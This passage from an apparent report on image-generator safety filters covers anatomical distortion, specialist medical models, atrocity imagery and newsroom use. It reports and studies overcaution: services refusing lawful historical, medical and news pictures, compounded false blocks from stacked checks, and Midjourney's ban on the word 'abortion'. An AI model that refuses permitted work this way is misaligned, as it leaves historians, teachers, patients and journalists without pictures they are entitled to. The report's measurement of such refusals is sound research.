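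When Friedrich and colleagues filtered nudity and other unsafe images out of their training data, general image quality hardly changed, which is weak evidence against the filter theory. But their scores did not measure whether people had the right number of limbs, and their training images came from generators that could already draw people fairly well. Stability AI may also have removed a much larger share of its data.

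To test whether the nudity filter caused the distorted bodies, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one with the filter and one without. They would have both generate clothed people standing, sitting and lying down, and have people count the anatomical errors. If the filter is the cause, the filtered copy should make many more errors on reclining bodies but few or no more on hands. Without this comparison, the distorted pictures show that the model drew anatomy badly, but not that the filter was the reason.

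### Could specialist medical models fill the gap?

A developer could keep nudity and wounds out of a general generator and leave medical pictures to specialist models with restricted access. Several specialist models already exist. *Exploring the Potential of DALL-E 2 in Pediatric Dermatology* found that DALL·E 2 was mostly accurate only for acne. It contrasts this with an earlier study that fine-tuned GLIDE on 10,015 close-up images of skin and got the most accurate pictures for moles and melanoma. OpenAI had publicly released only a version of GLIDE filtered to remove people, so the earlier study presumably used that one. If so, a filtered general model can work as a starting point for a medical one.

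Other teams train their own models from scratch. *Developing and Integrating Virtual Reality Courses in Medical Education* describes a German medical-training project that trained a diffusion model on public pictures of skin lesions. The model can place a lesion on a virtual patient's skin and control its shape, and a medical expert checked every lesion it produced.

*BreastGAN* (Chartier, Watt and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that shows patients what they might look like after breast augmentation. The researchers trained it on 1,235 pairs of before-and-after photographs from one surgeon's patients. Because the model turns one kind of photograph into another, it would be of little use to someone who wanted pornography, but it also can't illustrate an infection, a tumour or a mastectomy.

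Wang and colleagues conclude that medical generators work best when doctors give them a narrow task and a fixed structure to follow, such as an organ's outline. A generator's success with X-rays or scans doesn't show that it could draw a textbook illustration. In *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, Simka (2026) thinks a specialist model for anatomical illustration is possible but would not pay for itself, because too few people draw medical illustrations for a living. He expects the ability to come as a by-product of work on more profitable tasks, such as planning surgery.

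A broad specialist model would also bring back some of the original risk. It would have to draw naked bodies well to illustrate any condition of the breast or genitals. If the developer released it as an adaptor for an open-weight generator, anyone could use it for other purposes. Hospitals could keep it on a controlled service, but then a patient, a schoolteacher or a small charity might not have access.

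A restricted model is therefore a good substitute when an institution needs many pictures of the same kind and has both the data and the experts to check the results. People who occasionally need an unusual picture would do better with a general service that could recognise a medical request, though they would still need an expert to check the result.

### Pictures of atrocities and the objections to them

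Historical pictures can set off several safeguards at once. A picture of a slave auction may involve race, nudity, chains and violence. If a service has three checks that each wrongly block 20% of such requests, and their mistakes are independent, only about 51% of the requests (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would get through.

The available figures give only an indirect idea of how often a service refuses a lawful picture of slavery or genocide, because they combine history with other subjects. Park and colleagues' rate of 27.0% covers historical conflict together with subjects such as combat sports. Cheng and colleagues found refusal rates from 0% to 86.5% in categories of violence and discrimination that mix history with modern and fictional scenes.

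In a history lesson, a misleadingly mild picture may be worse than a refusal. A generator edited to avoid violence and suffering might respond to a prompt about a concentration camp with healthy, well-dressed prisoners. A test would need to count such pictures as failures, with historians comparing them to photographs and written records. The butterflies in the picture of electroconvulsive therapy show that generators can soften a difficult subject, whatever the cause.

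A swastika belongs in a school textbook's drawing of a Nazi rally, but it may look the same on a modern extremist recruitment poster. Removing the symbol from the model would prevent both uses. A company that runs the model as a service can instead judge each request, although users can lie about their purpose. When OpenAI introduced image generation with GPT-4o in March 2025, it allowed hateful symbols in educational or neutral contexts as long as the picture did not endorse extremism.

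Platforms also set different limits. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) compared the safety guidelines of five platforms and tested five models on depictions of people that might involve stigma. They argue that safety is hard to define, which makes it hard to say how much a filter applied to everyone should remove.

Some historians and museums would not want image generators to make many of these pictures. UNESCO warned in 2024 that generated content could distort the history of the Holocaust. In 2025, the Auschwitz memorial museum condemned social-media pages that posted generated pictures of supposed victims of the camp. A realistic picture of an invented prisoner can displace the record of a real one, and Holocaust deniers can cite it as proof that other pictures are fake too.

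These objections apply most strongly to pictures that look like photographs of real events, and much less to a labelled drawing of a uniform, a diagram of a slave ship or a reconstruction of a destroyed synagogue based on its plans. A developer could therefore limit photorealistic pictures of atrocities and still allow drawings, but removing concepts such as chains, weapons or symbols from the model would prevent both.

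### What newsrooms could still use

News organisations have less use for photorealistic generated pictures than the events they cover might suggest. Under the Associated Press's 2023 guidance on generative AI, for example, staff may not use it to add anything to a news photograph or take anything out. The agency also won't distribute generated pictures that give a false impression of reality, unless the picture itself is the news and is clearly labelled. A newsroom with such rules loses almost nothing it could publish when a model can't generate a convincing photograph of a bombed street.

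Generated pictures of real events can draw objections even when they are used with good intentions. In 2023, Amnesty International used generated pictures of police violence at protests in Colombia, saying it wanted to protect real protesters from reprisals. Photojournalists objected that the pictures could undermine trust in genuine evidence, and Amnesty withdrew them.

Illustrations are a more realistic loss. A newspaper might want a drawing for an opinion piece on gun control or a cartoon about a war. The Intercept (2023) reported that Midjourney had banned pictures of sexual organs and the word "abortion" in prompts, so someone illustrating an article about abortion law could not name the subject in a prompt. One user complained that the bans made it hard to create images with feminist themes.

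Newsrooms can also use generated pictures to explain events that nobody photographed. A graphics team might use witness statements and plans to reconstruct how a fire spread through a building or where soldiers stood during an attack. The picture needs a clear label and doesn't have to look like a photograph, but the model still has to be able to draw fires, weapons and damaged buildings. A filter like Friedrich and colleagues', which removed weapons and disasters, could therefore affect reconstructions much more than it affects the COCO scores used to judge it.

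A service that inspects uploads could also refuse to edit an image because of what the original shows. For example, a designer may want to turn a news photograph into a labelled illustration, or translate the words on a graphic about a massacre. OVERT uses only written prompts, so it doesn't measure these refusals. Researchers could measure them by uploading published news photographs and graphics of wars, disasters and crime scenes, asking for edits that newsroom rules allow, and comparing the refusal rate with the rate for the same edits to pictures of sport or weather.
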